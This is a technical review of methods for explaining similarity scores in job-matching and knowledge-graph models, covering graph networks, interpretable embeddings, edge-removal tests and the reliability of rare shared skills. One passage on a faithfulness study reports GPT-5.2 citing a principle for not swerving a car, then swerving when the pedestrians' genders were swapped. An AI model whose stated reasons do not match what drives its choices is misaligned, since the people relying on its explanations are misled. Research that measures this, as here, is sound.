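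OKRA's nDCG over the first ten results was 0.769 on a recruitment agency's data, compared with 0.407 for the best model that used only text. On public data from Zhaopin, a Chinese job site, OKRA scored 0.853 and the best text-only model 0.741. A simpler version without separate candidate and company embeddings scored 0.681 on the agency's data and 0.644 on Zhaopin. On this evidence, using a graph can improve accuracy considerably, although the simpler graph models did worse than the best text models on Zhaopin.

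The explanations are less well tested, and no job seekers, employers or recruiters have evaluated them. They consist of attention values, which indicate how strongly the network drew on each node and edge but are not shares of the score. Schellingerhout and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary attention values don't show whether a node helped or hurt a match, so their design uses several sets of attention values to separate the two.

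OKRA also may not distinguish one skill from another. Nodes with little text start with random embeddings, and the program gives each skill a new identity in every extracted subgraph so that the model can't memorise items from the test set. If the description is complete, the network can learn that a candidate and a vacancy share a skill, but it can't tell SQL from communication unless their surroundings in the graph differ. An explanation that highlighted "SQL" would then show a name that the model hadn't used in its calculation.

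### Job titles compared in a skill graph

*Towards Explainable Job Title Matching* (Zadykian, Andrade and Afli, 2025) uses the graph more indirectly to compare job titles. The researchers link each job to the skills whose descriptions have the most similar embeddings. They remove skills that more than 20% of jobs have, give more weight to skills with fewer links, and learn an embedding for each job from the resulting graph. A neural network then learns to convert the text embedding of a title into a graph embedding. The final score is the cosine between two converted embeddings.

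The shared skills shape the training, but the score is not a sum over them, so a list of shared skills needs separate evidence that it faithfully explains the score. Zadykian and colleagues present such lists for one good and one poor match, and argue that the lists show whether a similarity comes from meaningful or spurious overlap. Their method doesn't establish this, because it does not test whether the score depends on the listed skills. The graph isn't an independent source of facts either, since text embeddings were used to assign skills to each job.

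The study's most useful idea is to measure errors separately for unrelated, moderately related and closely related titles. The table shows the root mean square error (lower is better) for four of the five models.

| Model | All pairs | Unrelated | Moderately related | Closely related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBERT, not fine-tuned | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| MPNet, not fine-tuned | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
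| MPNet, fine-tuned | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| MPNet, fine-tuned, with graph | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Adding the graph reduced the error for closely related titles from 0.18 to 0.11, but more than doubled it for unrelated ones. A model that gave higher scores to everything would show the same pattern, as JobBERT does without fine-tuning. The graph may have made the scores for close matches more accurate, or it may have raised all the scores. The target scores in this test are cosines between embeddings of job descriptions, so the error measures agreement with another embedding model rather than with human judgement.

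### Embeddings with interpretable parts

Other researchers keep the embedding but give its parts a meaning. *SBERT studies Meaning Representations* (Opitz and Frank, 2022) introduces S3BERT, which divides a text embedding of 384 numbers into 15 named sections of 16 numbers each and an unnamed residual of 144. The named sections cover aspects such as negation, quantity and who did what to whom. The model is trained so that, for example, the similarity of two sentences' negation sections approximates how well graphs of the sentences' meaning agree on negation. A second training objective keeps the overall score close to that of the original model.

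Since the sections don't overlap, the cosine splits up exactly:

cos(A, B) = Σₖ wₖ × cos(Aₖ, Bₖ), with wₖ = (|Aₖ| × |Bₖ|) / (|A| × |B|)

Here k runs over the 15 named sections and the residual. This decomposition does not reduce accuracy. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the correlation with human ratings was 83.7 out of 100 for S3BERT and 83.1 for the original model. Without the second objective, S3BERT's correlation fell to 51.7, so the named aspects alone are a poor substitute for the original score.

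On the same test, the similarity of the residual alone has a rank correlation of 99.3 with the full score, so removing every named section would hardly change the order of the pairs. The section names are also only approximate. The "negation" section has a correlation of 33 with the measure it was trained to match, compared with 75 for the quantity section. Opitz and colleagues add that someone has to define the aspects in advance, and that the similarity of two sections is interpretable but the numbers in them are not.

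*Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning* (Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla, 2024) does something similar for nodes in a graph. Its method, DiSeNE, trains the embeddings so that each dimension accounts for its own part of the graph, with as little overlap as possible. That part consists of the edges for which the dimension contributes more than its average. In a graph of jobs, one dimension might correspond to a cluster of hospital jobs, and its term in the dot product would show how much that cluster added to the score.

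On Cora, a network of scientific papers, these parts matched known communities with an average F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.36 for DeepWalk. On a protein network, the average F1 was only 0.52, and one of the competing methods did better. DiSeNE was almost as accurate as the best method at predicting edges that the researchers had hidden. Its better version scored 0.04 lower on Cora and at most 0.01 lower on the other three networks. However, DiSeNE only produces a list of regions, and a person still has to name them.

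### When the graph is incomplete

These studies give only limited support to the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate. SEEK, OKRA and S3BERT mostly match or beat their baselines, and DiSeNE loses little accuracy. The clearest loss is in the job-title study, where it affects unrelated pairs.

A more serious problem is that building the score from shared entities makes it depend on the graph. A missing edge can then change the ranking and keep someone from getting an interview, whereas it would only make the list of shared entities worse if the explanation were separate from the score.

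*JobMatchAI* shows how large this effect could be. Its résumé parser is right 94% of the time when it names a skill, but it finds only 12% of the skills present. Suppose a job requires ten skills, all ten are in the program's data, and an applicant's résumé mentions every one. The parser would find about one of them. Without the bonus for related skills, the skills factor would be 0.1 instead of 1, and the applicant's total score, which has a maximum of 1, would fall by 0.315. The explanation would accurately report the low skills score, even though the résumé lists every required skill. A parser that found about half of the skills but made more errors raised nDCG from 0.791 to 0.817, and the developers now plan to redesign the parser.

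This approach works least well for items that are poorly described. SEEK predicted no interaction between surfactant protein B, which is found in the lungs, and part of the receptor for a growth factor called GM-CSF. Yet the literature suggests that both are involved in the same lung disease. The Gene Ontology contains little information about either protein, and the aspects they share are very general. Sousa and colleagues think this may be why the model failed. A new occupation or a newly published film would have the same problem.

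A biologist who saw only general aspects behind this negative prediction would have reason to distrust it, so the explanation is more useful to her than a prediction alone. But two unrelated proteins would produce much the same list of aspects, so she couldn't tell from the explanation whether the proteins are unrelated or just poorly studied.

A text embedding can help with such items, because a model can compare two descriptions even when the graph has no edges for them. This is a good reason to keep something like the semantic factor in *JobMatchAI*, but the embedding then matters most where shared entities explain the least.

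## Does the score change when the listed entities are removed?

We can test whether a score depends on the listed skills by deleting one of them and recomputing the score. A weaker test, which needs no deletion, is to check whether items that share more in the graph have closer embeddings.

### Do items that share more lie closer together?

Hubert, Paulheim and colleagues tested this on six knowledge graphs in *Do Similar Entities have Similar Embeddings?* (Extended Semantic Web Conference, 2024). They collected all the triples each entity appears in, replaced the entity with a placeholder, and computed the Jaccard similarity of two entities' sets of triples. In a graph with only "requires" edges, this is the measure that gave the two analysts 0.5. A second version compares two-step paths and ignores the middle node, so people in different German cities still match on living in Germany.

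Hubert and colleagues then rank each entity's nearest neighbours twice, by this measure and by the cosine of the embeddings. To compare the rankings, they take the fraction of the top d entries that the two rankings share, and average it over all depths d. Suppose the jobs nearest to the fraud analyst are, in order, auditor, hospital data analyst and accountant in the graph, and hospital data analyst, insurance clerk and auditor by cosine. The agreement is (0 + 1/2 + 2/3) / 3, or 0.39.

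The study compared RDF2Vec, which learns from random walks, with seven models trained for link prediction. The table shows the agreement over the ten nearest neighbours for five of these eight models, using direct links.

| Graph | RDF2Vec | TransE | DistMult | TuckER | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFB | 0.131 | 0.456 | 0.463 | 0.712 | 0.505 |
| Codex-S | 0.043 | 0.266 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.495 |
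| YAGO4-19K | 0.154 | 0.301 | 0.350 | 0.461 | 0.368 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.033 | 0.178 | 0.245 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| Codex-M | 0.019 | 0.101 | 0.212 | 0.239 | 0.343 |
| DBpedia50 | 0.053 | 0.123 | 0.144 | 0.166 | 0.146 |

Random rankings would agree at about 0.003 even on the smallest of these graphs, so the embeddings do reflect shared triples, but the agreement is often poor. On DBpedia50, this may be partly because entities have fewer than three triples on average, so many of them probably tie for nearest and are ordered arbitrarily.

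Agreement also varies between types of entity within a graph. On YAGO4-19K, TransE scores 0.636 for Spanish municipalities but only 0.325 for music playlists, for which TuckER scores 0.627. Similarly, a job site's model could produce scores that follow shared skills for nurses but not for analysts. Link prediction accuracy doesn't reliably indicate agreement either, since Hubert and colleagues found that the two generally correlate only moderately.

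Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the scores depend on the shared entities. If jobs with the same skills also tend to have the same employers, a model that uses only employers will place those jobs close together.

### How Daza and colleagues test an explanation

Daza and colleagues change the graph and watch the score. They train a two-layer graph neural network without labels and explain the cosine between two nodes by giving every edge a value. They ask for three things from such an explanation:

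- It should be actionable, meaning that keeping or discarding edges according to their values changes the score in a predictable direction.
- It should be consistent, meaning that keeping the high-value edges has a different effect from keeping the low-value ones.
- It should be sparse, meaning that a small subset of the edges has the same effects.

To measure the first, a program splits the edges at a threshold. It computes the embeddings once with only the edges above the threshold and once with only those below. If y is the original score and yₐ and y_b are the two new ones, then

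- Fidₐ = yₐ − y
- Fid_b = y_b − y

For the second, they count how often each of these is positive and negative over many pairs of nodes. If Fidₐ is positive a₁ times and negative a₂ times, and Fid_b is positive b₁ times and negative b₂ times, then

effect overlap = [min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₂, b₂)] / [max(a₁, b₁) + max(a₂, b₂)]

An overlap of 0 means that one half of the edges always raises the score and the other always lowers it. When every score either rises or falls, the overlap formula simplifies to (1 − g) / (1 + g), where g is the difference between the fraction of pairs whose score rises with the high-value edges and the fraction whose score rises with the low-value edges. If these fractions are 95% and 10%, g is 0.85 and the overlap is 0.08.

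As the formulas are written, the program multiplies each edge by its explanation value. Gradient methods give negative values to edges below their threshold, so those edges would enter the network with negative weights. The test would be easier to interpret if the program only kept or deleted edges.

### Gradients and GNNExplainer

Daza and colleagues compare three ways of assigning a value to each edge. The first is the gradient of the score with respect to the edge, and the second is integrated gradients, described earlier for text. Both give positive values to edges that raise the score and negative values to edges that lower it. The third, GNNExplainer, searches for a mask of values between 0 and 1 that preserves the network's output.

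The tests use embeddings from four training methods. Graph autoencoders (GAE) and their variational version (VGAE) learn to reconstruct the graph's edges, Deep Graph Infomax (DGI) relates each node to a summary of the whole graph, and GRACE compares altered copies of the graph. The seven graphs are three citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed), two networks of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel), a network of actors (Actor) and part of DBpedia. The table shows results for GNNExplainer (GNNE) and integrated gradients (IG) on five of the 28 combinations of training method and graph.

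| Embeddings and graph | GNNE, Fidₐ | GNNE, Fid_b | GNNE, overlap | IG, Fidₐ | IG, Fid_b | IG, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE, Cora | 0.133 | 0.019 | 0.451 | 0.279 | −0.067 | 0.013 |
| VGAE, Squirrel | 0.363 | 0.399 | 0.450 | 0.766 | −0.400 | 0.042 |
| GAE, DBpedia | 0.057 | −0.073 | 0.564 | 0.149 | −0.213 | 0.028 |
| GRACE, Actor | 0.016 | −0.185 | 0.511 | 0.012 | −0.443 | 0.217 |
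| DGI, Actor | −0.009 | −0.000 | 0.552 | −0.087 | −0.373 | 0.491 |

GNNExplainer's overlap is between about 0.4 and 0.6 throughout. The overlap for integrated gradients is below 0.1 in 22 of the 28 combinations, and four of the six exceptions use DGI.

Gradients are clearly better on this test, but GNNExplainer isn't as bad as Daza and colleagues suggest. They take an overlap near 0.5 to mean that keeping the high-value edges raises the score in about half the cases and lowers it in the rest. By the simplified formula, however, two 50/50 outcomes would give an overlap of 1, while an overlap of 0.5 means a gap of 33 percentage points. The test also favors methods that give signed values. GNNExplainer is designed to preserve the score, so by that standard Fidₐ should be close to zero, and an edge that lowers the score may belong in the explanation.

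Daza and colleagues write that with gradient methods, keeping the edges above the threshold always raises the score, but their own results for DGI on the Actor graph show an average change of −0.009 for plain gradients and −0.087 for integrated gradients. They suggest that DGI's embeddings are worse on graphs like this one, where linked nodes are often dissimilar.

The exception covers more cases in their additional experiments. When they combine DGI with GraphSAGE, another kind of graph neural network, keeping either half of the edges lowers the average score on all six graphs other than DBpedia. On Pubmed, keeping the edges that plain gradients mark as helpful lowers it by 0.651, and keeping the harmful ones lowers it by 0.604. Daza and colleagues treat this combination as a special case, but DGI with a third network, MixHop, also has a negative average Fidₐ on every graph.

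The sparsity result is encouraging for anyone who wants a short list. With integrated gradients and GAE embeddings, the effects stayed almost the same when the program dropped the 90% of edges on each side with values closest to zero. But GAE is one of the training methods for which the explanations already worked well, and a tenth of the edges can still be a long list. Nodes in Squirrel have about 83 edges on average, so a two-layer network may draw on thousands of edges for a single pair.

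In one example from DBpedia, the plant genera *Lilium* and *Dendrobium* have a cosine similarity of 0.705. Integrated gradients assign the largest positive values to the edges leading to "Plant" and "Flowering Plant", two entities that a shared-entity list would also contain. GNNExplainer finds a few edges that raise the score, none of them directly linked to either genus. The study doesn't test lists made from the graph alone, but the same method of marking the edges to the listed entities, deleting them and recomputing the score would work for them.

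### Deleting skills from the two analysts' jobs

We know the right answer in the toy model, so we can use it to see what to expect from such a test. The table gives the cosine after deleting one skill, either from both jobs or only from the hospital data analyst job. Only the hospital job requires "patient records", and we suppose this skill accounts for half of that job's unshared squared length of 4.

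| Deleted skill | From both jobs | From the hospital job only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Communication | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Spreadsheets | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| SQL | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Patient records | not shared | 0.80 |

Removing communication from both jobs gives a score of 4/√(8 × 6), while removing it from only the hospital job gives 4/√(8 × 10). The dot product falls by the same amount either way, but removing the skill from both jobs shortens both embeddings, which offsets more of the loss.

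Both versions rank communication first and SQL last, which matches the skills' actual contributions and is the reverse of the IDF ranking. Deleting SQL from both jobs shows how similar they would be if neither required it, whereas deleting it from one is closer to what a job seeker wants to know, such as whether a profile would still match without SQL.

Deleting "patient records" raises the score by 0.07, a bigger change than deleting SQL causes in either version. To show what the score depends on, a site would therefore need a second list of the unshared skills that lower it.

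The drops also can't be read as shares of the score. Removing one skill at a time from both jobs gives three drops that add up to 0.28, but removing all three together lowers the score from 0.73 to zero.

### Re-encode, retrain or rewrite

With a graph neural network, a program can delete the edge between a job and SQL, rerun the trained network and compare the scores. If the network samples neighbours at random, as LinkedIn's does, both runs must use the same sample, because otherwise the sampling may change the score.

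Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish between taking an edge out of the graph and leaving it in place but blocking the message it carries. If a node averages the messages of three neighbours and we delete the edges to two of them, the remaining neighbour's weight rises from 1/3 to 1. If we block those two messages instead, its weight stays at 1/3.

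Di Mauro and colleagues compared two kinds of removal, deleting an edge and silencing its message, in models that classify whole graphs. They built a ranking of edges for each kind and tested both rankings under both kinds. In GIN, a network that adds up messages, the two kinds gave the same results, as their theory predicts. In networks that adjust for degree or use attention, how the rankings compared depended on the kind of removal in 10 of 11 cases. In nine of these, each ranking did better under the kind used to build it. They don't call either kind correct. Deleting the edge seems right for asking what would happen if the job didn't require SQL, and silencing the message for asking what that message contributed to the present score.

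If embeddings were learned from random walks or link prediction and are stored in a lookup table, deleting an edge has no effect until the model is retrained. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) defines a necessary explanation of a predicted link as the smallest set of training triples whose removal, followed by retraining, worsens the link's rank the most. Minimizing the set and maximizing the drop in rank can conflict. If removing one triple moves a prediction down 15 places and removing two moves it down 30, neither explanation is simply better. Comparing entity lists of different lengths needs the same care, since deleting five skills will usually change a score more than deleting two.

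Fully retraining for every explanation takes a lot of computation, so most programs estimate its effect, for example from gradients or by relearning only some of the embeddings. Retraining is also noisy, because two runs on the same graph can produce different cosines. A fair test would compare several runs with the edge and several without it.

With a text encoder, deleting the edge from the fraud analyst to SQL doesn't change the score, whether or not the word "SQL" mattered. To test whether it did, the program has to remove the word from the advertisement, along with any phrases that mean the same thing. Researchers who study text models commonly run two tests, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* explains. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are deleted, and sufficiency measures whether the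 model makes the same prediction from those words alone. For a similarity score, the cosine can replace confidence.

### When a removal test misleads

As with SEEK's protein pairs, a score can depend on an entity and still not change when we delete it, because other entities support the same result. Lonardi and colleagues' experiments suggest the same. They took 50 links that a model called ComplEx had ranked first, removed the explanations found by several programs and retrained the model. Between 72% and 96% of the links still ranked first. The most effective program, Kelpie, removed about four triples on average and left 72% ranked first. When limited to one triple, it left 78%, so the extra triples made little difference. Other triples probably supported the same predictions, though the programs may also have missed the important ones, and a link's score can fall while the link still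 ranks first.

The remedy is to delete skills in groups as well as one at a time. With three listed skills, a program can test all seven possible groups, counting single skills, but with ten skills the number of groups rises to 1,023.

Another problem is that large deletions can give the model inputs unlike any in its training data. A job with no skills may get a strange embedding regardless of which skills we removed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that deleting words can also remove useful context. Deleting an item from a bulleted list of requirements is safer than deleting a word mid-sentence.

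One response is to retrain the model on inputs with the features removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. *F-Fidelity* (2024) criticizes the amount of training this takes, since ROAR, the best-known version of this test, needs a separate model for each explanation method compared. It describes an alternative for graphs that removes small, randomly chosen parts of an explanation, which keeps the inputs closer to real ones.

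Retraining also makes an unchanged score harder to interpret. If we delete SQL from the whole catalogue and retrain, the new model may learn to rely on another skill that usually occurs with SQL and give the two analysts the same score as before. This would show that the data contain a substitute for SQL, but not that the original model ignored it. For a graph neural network or a text encoder, it is therefore better to keep the trained model and make small deletions in its input. Lookup-table embeddings don't allow this, so an unchanged score is weaker evidence that the original model ignored the deleted skill.

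A drop in the score also needs a comparison. In the experiments with DGI and GraphSAGE, nearly any change to the graph made nodes less similar, so a drop after deleting a listed skill would seem to confirm almost any list. A useful control is to delete another of the same job's skills that is about equally common across jobs. The skills should be matched this way because some networks, such as LightGCN, reduce the influence of common nodes, so deleting a rare skill can change the score more just because it is rare.

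Suppose deleting SQL lowers the score by 0.05, and deleting unshared skills that, like SQL, have about 100 jobs lowers it by 0.04 on average. Then only 0.01 of the drop can be attributed to SQL being shared. To test the ranking instead, the control should be a shared skill that isn't on the list.

### Can a reader predict nearby scores?

A removal test shows whether the score depends on an entity, but a reader also has to learn something true about the model from the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test this for language models that explain their own answers. An observer, itself a language model, sees a question and the answer, then predicts how the first model will answer a slightly different question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

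normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. A negative gain means the explanation made the observer less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease and employee turnover. The questions in each pair differed in at most two features, and both came from real data because invented changes can produce medically impossible patients. The gain was between 11% and 37% for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. But 5–15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the pedestrians' genders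 were swapped.

They also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This drop is evidence, as they argue, that a model's own explanations contain information about it that another model's explanations lack. But most of the gain remained even though the other model had no access to the original calculation. A shared-entity list made from the graph alone might therefore help readers predict scores, and a test should compare it with a list derived from the model.

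A similarity score is a number, so when the test is applied to shared-entity lists, it should measure the average error of the predictions instead of their accuracy. In the toy model, suppose an observer knows that the two analysts score 0.73 and must predict the score after the hospital job loses one skill. A simple observer might assume that the score falls by that skill's percentage of the total weight. Without any weights, it treats the three skills equally.

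| Skill removed from the hospital job | Actual score | Predicted, equal weights | Predicted, IDF weights | Predicted, shares of the dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Spreadsheets | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| SQL | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Average error | | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The actual shares of the dot product reduce the error by about 30%, while the IDF weights nearly triple it. A reader who believed the IDF weights would therefore understand this model less well than one who had seen no weights.

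The choice of baseline matters just as much. An observer who sees the full skill lists of both jobs can work out which skills they share, so the names of the shared skills add nothing, and only their order or weights can help. If the observer sees only the job titles, the names will probably help, but perhaps only because they describe the jobs, not the model.

The nearby cases should be real jobs that differ from the original by one or two skills. A catalogue of 1,000 occupations may contain few of these, while a site with millions of advertisements should have plenty. For a text encoder, the wording would also have to be similar. Otherwise, the observer would be trying to predict the effect of differences that the list doesn't cover.

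Language models are cheap to use as observers, but they may predict the output without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that observers often predicted a classifier's output by solving the classification task themselves. On several datasets, observers given only the task and the class names scored above 0.7, although always giving the correct label would have scored 0.5 on the balanced test cases. Adding explanations changed their predictions little. Hiding the class names didn't solve the problem, because the best-scoring "explanation" then was one that revealed the hidden names.

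An observer asked to predict the similarity score for two analyst jobs could guess that it is high from general knowledge of the jobs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) includes human users as well as language models, and a test of shared-entity lists should too, though recruiters could also guess scores from what they know about jobs. Poché and colleagues recommend using more cases where the classifier is wrong. For a job site, these would be pairs whose scores surprise people who know both jobs, such as two nearly identical posts with a low score.

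## Does a rare shared entity show a real likeness?

Two jobs may have little in common even if their score depends on a listed skill, because a model can respond to a coincidence or a data error. We can study what shared skills show about the jobs themselves without using an embedding. Most of the ranking formulas put the rarest shared entity first, on the assumption that rarer entities are better evidence of a real likeness.

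### The case for rarity

Pesquita, Faria and colleagues (2009) give the usual argument in *Semantic Similarity in Biomedical Ontologies*. Two proteins are more likely to share a frequent term than a rare one, so sharing a frequent term is weaker evidence that they are alike.

The toy catalogue lets us put numbers on this. If its jobs had acquired their skills independently, a random job would require a given skill with probability n/N, and two random jobs would both require it with probability (n/N)². That gives the 64% for communication and 1% for SQL mentioned earlier, and 25% for spreadsheets. Information theory measures the surprise of an event by the negative logarithm of its probability, which for a shared skill is

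−log (n/N)² = 2 × log(N/n) = 2 × IDF

With base-2 logarithms, a shared skill in communication carries 0.6 bits of surprise, one in spreadsheets 2 bits and one in SQL 6.6 bits. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their surprises add. The total IDF of a pair's shared skills therefore measures how unlikely that combination is. This is the best argument for weighting by specificity, and it supports IDF in particular, because the sizes of the Adamic–Adar and resource allocation weights don't correspond to this probability.

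The argument shows only that two jobs are unlikely to share SQL by accident. Pesquita and colleagues go further and call the common term "less meaningful", but an unlikely overlap can also be unimportant. For example, two films may be the only ones in a catalogue shot in a particular village and have nothing else in common. SQL is also less exclusive than it may seem at 1% of jobs. The 100 jobs that require it form 4,950 pairs, which can't all be close matches.

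### Many chances for a rare match

A shared-entity list shows the rare skills that two jobs have in common, but not the thousands of others they could have had in common. Suppose a catalogue of 1,000 jobs uses 2,000 rare skills, and each job has a 1% chance of requiring each skill. About 10 jobs then require any given skill. Two random jobs share a particular one with probability 0.01², or 1 in 10,000, so it carries twice as much surprise as SQL. But with 2,000 such skills, a random pair shares 0.2 of them on average, and the chance of sharing at least one is

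1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

About 90,000 of the catalogue's 499,500 pairs would therefore share an impressive-looking skill and have no other connection. A second match is much better evidence, because only 1.8% of random pairs share two or more of these skills, and 0.1% share three or more.

Longer lists share more entities by chance. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (Catalano and Mantegna, 2026) gives the expected number as d × d′ / V, where d and d′ are the lengths of the lists and V is the size of the vocabulary. In the example, each job has about 20 skills from a vocabulary of 2,000, so two jobs would share about 0.2 skills by chance (20 × 20 / 2,000). Doubling the length of both lists would quadruple that number. A larger vocabulary would reduce it unless the lists also grew enough to offset this.

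This formula treats all entities as equally popular. When they aren't, chance overlap is larger by a factor of roughly 1 + ρ, where ρ is the variance of the entities' popularity divided by the square of its mean. For the toy catalogue's three skills, ρ is 0.38, which raises the expected overlap from 0.65 to 0.90 skills. (We get the same 0.90 by adding 64%, 25% and 1%.)

Catalano and Mantegna also measured how much overlap in real networks exceeds chance. In trade data for 2023, 95% of all pairs among 226 countries specialise in exporting at least one of the same products. They shuffled the network many times, keeping the number of products per country and countries per product fixed, and counted how often a pair shared at least as many products as in the real network. After correction for the number of pairs tested, only 672 of the 24,238 overlapping pairs, or less than 3%, shared significantly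 more products than expected by chance. A simpler test, which ignores how many countries specialise in each product, accepted 1,532 pairs, including all 672.

The test is strict, so some of the other pairs may still have real similarities. But sharing a product is, on its own, very weak evidence that two countries are alike.

### Errors and split labels look specific

Linking errors also matter more for rare entities. Suppose a program wrongly links a skill to five jobs. This hardly matters if 800 jobs really require the skill, but if only five do, half of its ten links are wrong, and only ten of the 45 pairs of jobs that seem to share it really do. IDF would still rank this skill far above SQL.

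Such errors are common enough to matter. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) estimates that the program SkillMatch extracted 1.2 million correct skill statements and 195,000 false ones from 234,000 job postings, so 86% were correct. If the links in a job graph were equally accurate and their errors independent, both links would be correct for only 74% of the skills that a random pair of jobs seemed to share.

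Some extraction errors turn a vague phrase into a specific skill. Decorte and colleagues compared their extraction program with another, IReRa, on a sentence about "front-end, back-end and cloud technologies". IReRa's five answers included designing cloud architecture, managing cloud storage, and cloud security and compliance, none of which the sentence mentions. These would probably rank higher in a list of shared entities than "cloud technologies", the skill the sentence supports.

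The taxonomy can also be wrong. ESCO gives many skills alternative names, and *Grading the Unannotated* (2026) found that about 10% of a sample of 30 weren't valid paraphrases. One gives "appraise sizable goods" as another name for "assess seizable goods", apparently because of a typo. A program that relied on this name could link an antiques valuer to a customs officer through a very rare skill. The sample came from names that share few words with the main label, so the error rate across ESCO is probably lower.

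A taxonomy can make a very common skill look rare by splitting it, as in the earlier example of "SQL" and "SQL queries". If someone divided communication into 16 skills with 50 jobs each, every one of those skills would have a higher IDF than SQL. Real taxonomies differ in how finely they divide skills. *Parametric and structure-aware information theory for multi-scale analysis of composition* (2026) describes occupations by O*NET's ratings of 35 skills, while *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) uses ESCO's 13,939 skills.

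### Rare in which catalogue?

Only 10% of the 1,000 jobs in the toy catalogue require SQL. Suppose 100 of the jobs are data jobs, and 80 of those require SQL. Two random data jobs then share SQL 64% of the time, as often as two random jobs in the full catalogue share communication. Sharing SQL helps to show that the hospital data analyst and the fraud analyst both do data work, but SQL is a generic skill when comparing only data jobs.

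HathiTrust, a digital library, has the same problem with search terms. "Mother" and "earth" each occur in fewer than 2% of the documents in a standard test collection, but in nearly a third of the whole books in HathiTrust's index. The books are about 200 times as long as the test documents, so they contain many more different words.

Job postings have also been listing more skills. Howell, Feldman and colleagues (2026) analysed 433.6 million US postings in *An economic geography dataset of U.S. skill specialization, relatedness, and complexity*. In the median county, the average number of skills per posting rose from 6.8 in 2010 to 11.1 in 2022, partly because the skill taxonomy expanded. If the vocabulary had stayed the same, this increase alone would make two random postings share about 2.7 times as many skills. IDF values calculated from the 2010 postings would make many of those matches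 look more surprising than they were.

An entity can also be rare among the items compared without being relevant to them. Saeed and colleagues define specificity by how often a path back from an entity leads to the right type of item. For films, the relation "director, then known for" scores 59%, and "director, then birthplace" scores 0.03%. If few films in a catalogue have a director from Burbank, Burbank could get a high IDF, even though nearly all paths back from directors' birthplaces lead to things other than films.

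### Skills that come in bundles

We can add the surprises of shared skills only if the skills are independent. Suppose the same 100 jobs that require SQL also require database design and data modelling. If we add the surprises of all three, the probability of sharing them appears to be one in a million. The actual probability is 1%, because any two jobs that share one of the skills share all three.

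*A Novel Drug-Mouse Phenotypic Similarity Method Detects Molecular Determinants of Drug Effects* deals with this by giving less weight to frequent terms and to terms that occur together. Its co-occurrence weight for two terms is −ln J, where J is the Jaccard similarity between the set of drugs and genes that have one term and the set that have the other. Terms that always occur together have a J of 1 and so a weight of zero. For jobs, a designer would want to keep one skill from each bundle of skills that occur together, since sharing a bundle is still some evidence that two jobs are alike.

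### Well-studied items resemble everything

Some items share many entities simply because people have described them thoroughly. *Revealing and avoiding bias in semantic similarity scores for protein pairs* reports that between 2001 and 2008, the average number of biological processes listed for a disease gene rose from 2.6 to 5.1, but only from 1.7 to 2.1 for other genes. By the formula for chance overlap, two disease genes with lists of average length in 2008 would share about six times as many processes by chance as two other genes.

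Kulmanov and Hoehndorf (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of annotation size on measures of semantic similarity*, show how misleading this can be. They used the similarity of proteins' Gene Ontology classes to predict which yeast proteins interact, then replaced every class with a random one while keeping the number of classes per protein the same. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that an interacting pair scores higher than another pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

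| Prediction | AUC, real classes | AUC, random classes |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast protein interactions | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Human protein interactions | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Mouse protein interactions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Gene–disease associations | 0.90 | 0.73 |

For yeast, most of the predictive power remained even though the shared classes had become meaningless, probably because well-studied proteins have both more known functions and more known interactions. Results for genes and diseases were better, but even there, random classes did much better than guessing.

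These figures come from Resnik's measure, combined using only each class's best match in the other protein. A longer list of classes gives more chances of a good match. When Kulmanov and Hoehndorf averaged over all pairs of classes instead, random classes scored only 0.52 for yeast.

In a test with random classes from different levels of the ontology, most measures gave higher average similarities for deeper classes. A measure that rewards specificity can therefore give proteins high similarity scores even when their specific classes were assigned at random.

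Research habits also affect how common a class looks. Pesquita and colleagues point out that classes for popular research topics have more recorded proteins, and therefore lower information content. They argue that two proteins are still more likely to share such a class, whatever the reason. This is true of the recorded proteins, but a biologist wants to know how common the function is among all proteins, and a function that few people have studied can be common in proteins but rare in the records.

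### When a common entity decides the match

Suppose a hospital group advertises 1,000 jobs, of which 700 require nurse registration and 10 require experience with a particular charting program. IDF gives the charting program about 13 times as much weight as registration. But a nurse can probably learn the program after starting, while an applicant who isn't registered can't legally do the job.

The information needed to avoid this ranking often exists. O*NET rates how important each of its 35 skills is to an occupation, from 1 to 5. ESCO marks some skills as essential to an occupation, and *The Delegation Divide* (2026) counts 8,229 distinct essential skills, excluding ESCO's knowledge items. An essential skill isn't necessarily a legal requirement, so a job site would still need to record licences separately. It could then list required licences first and use rarity only to order the rest.

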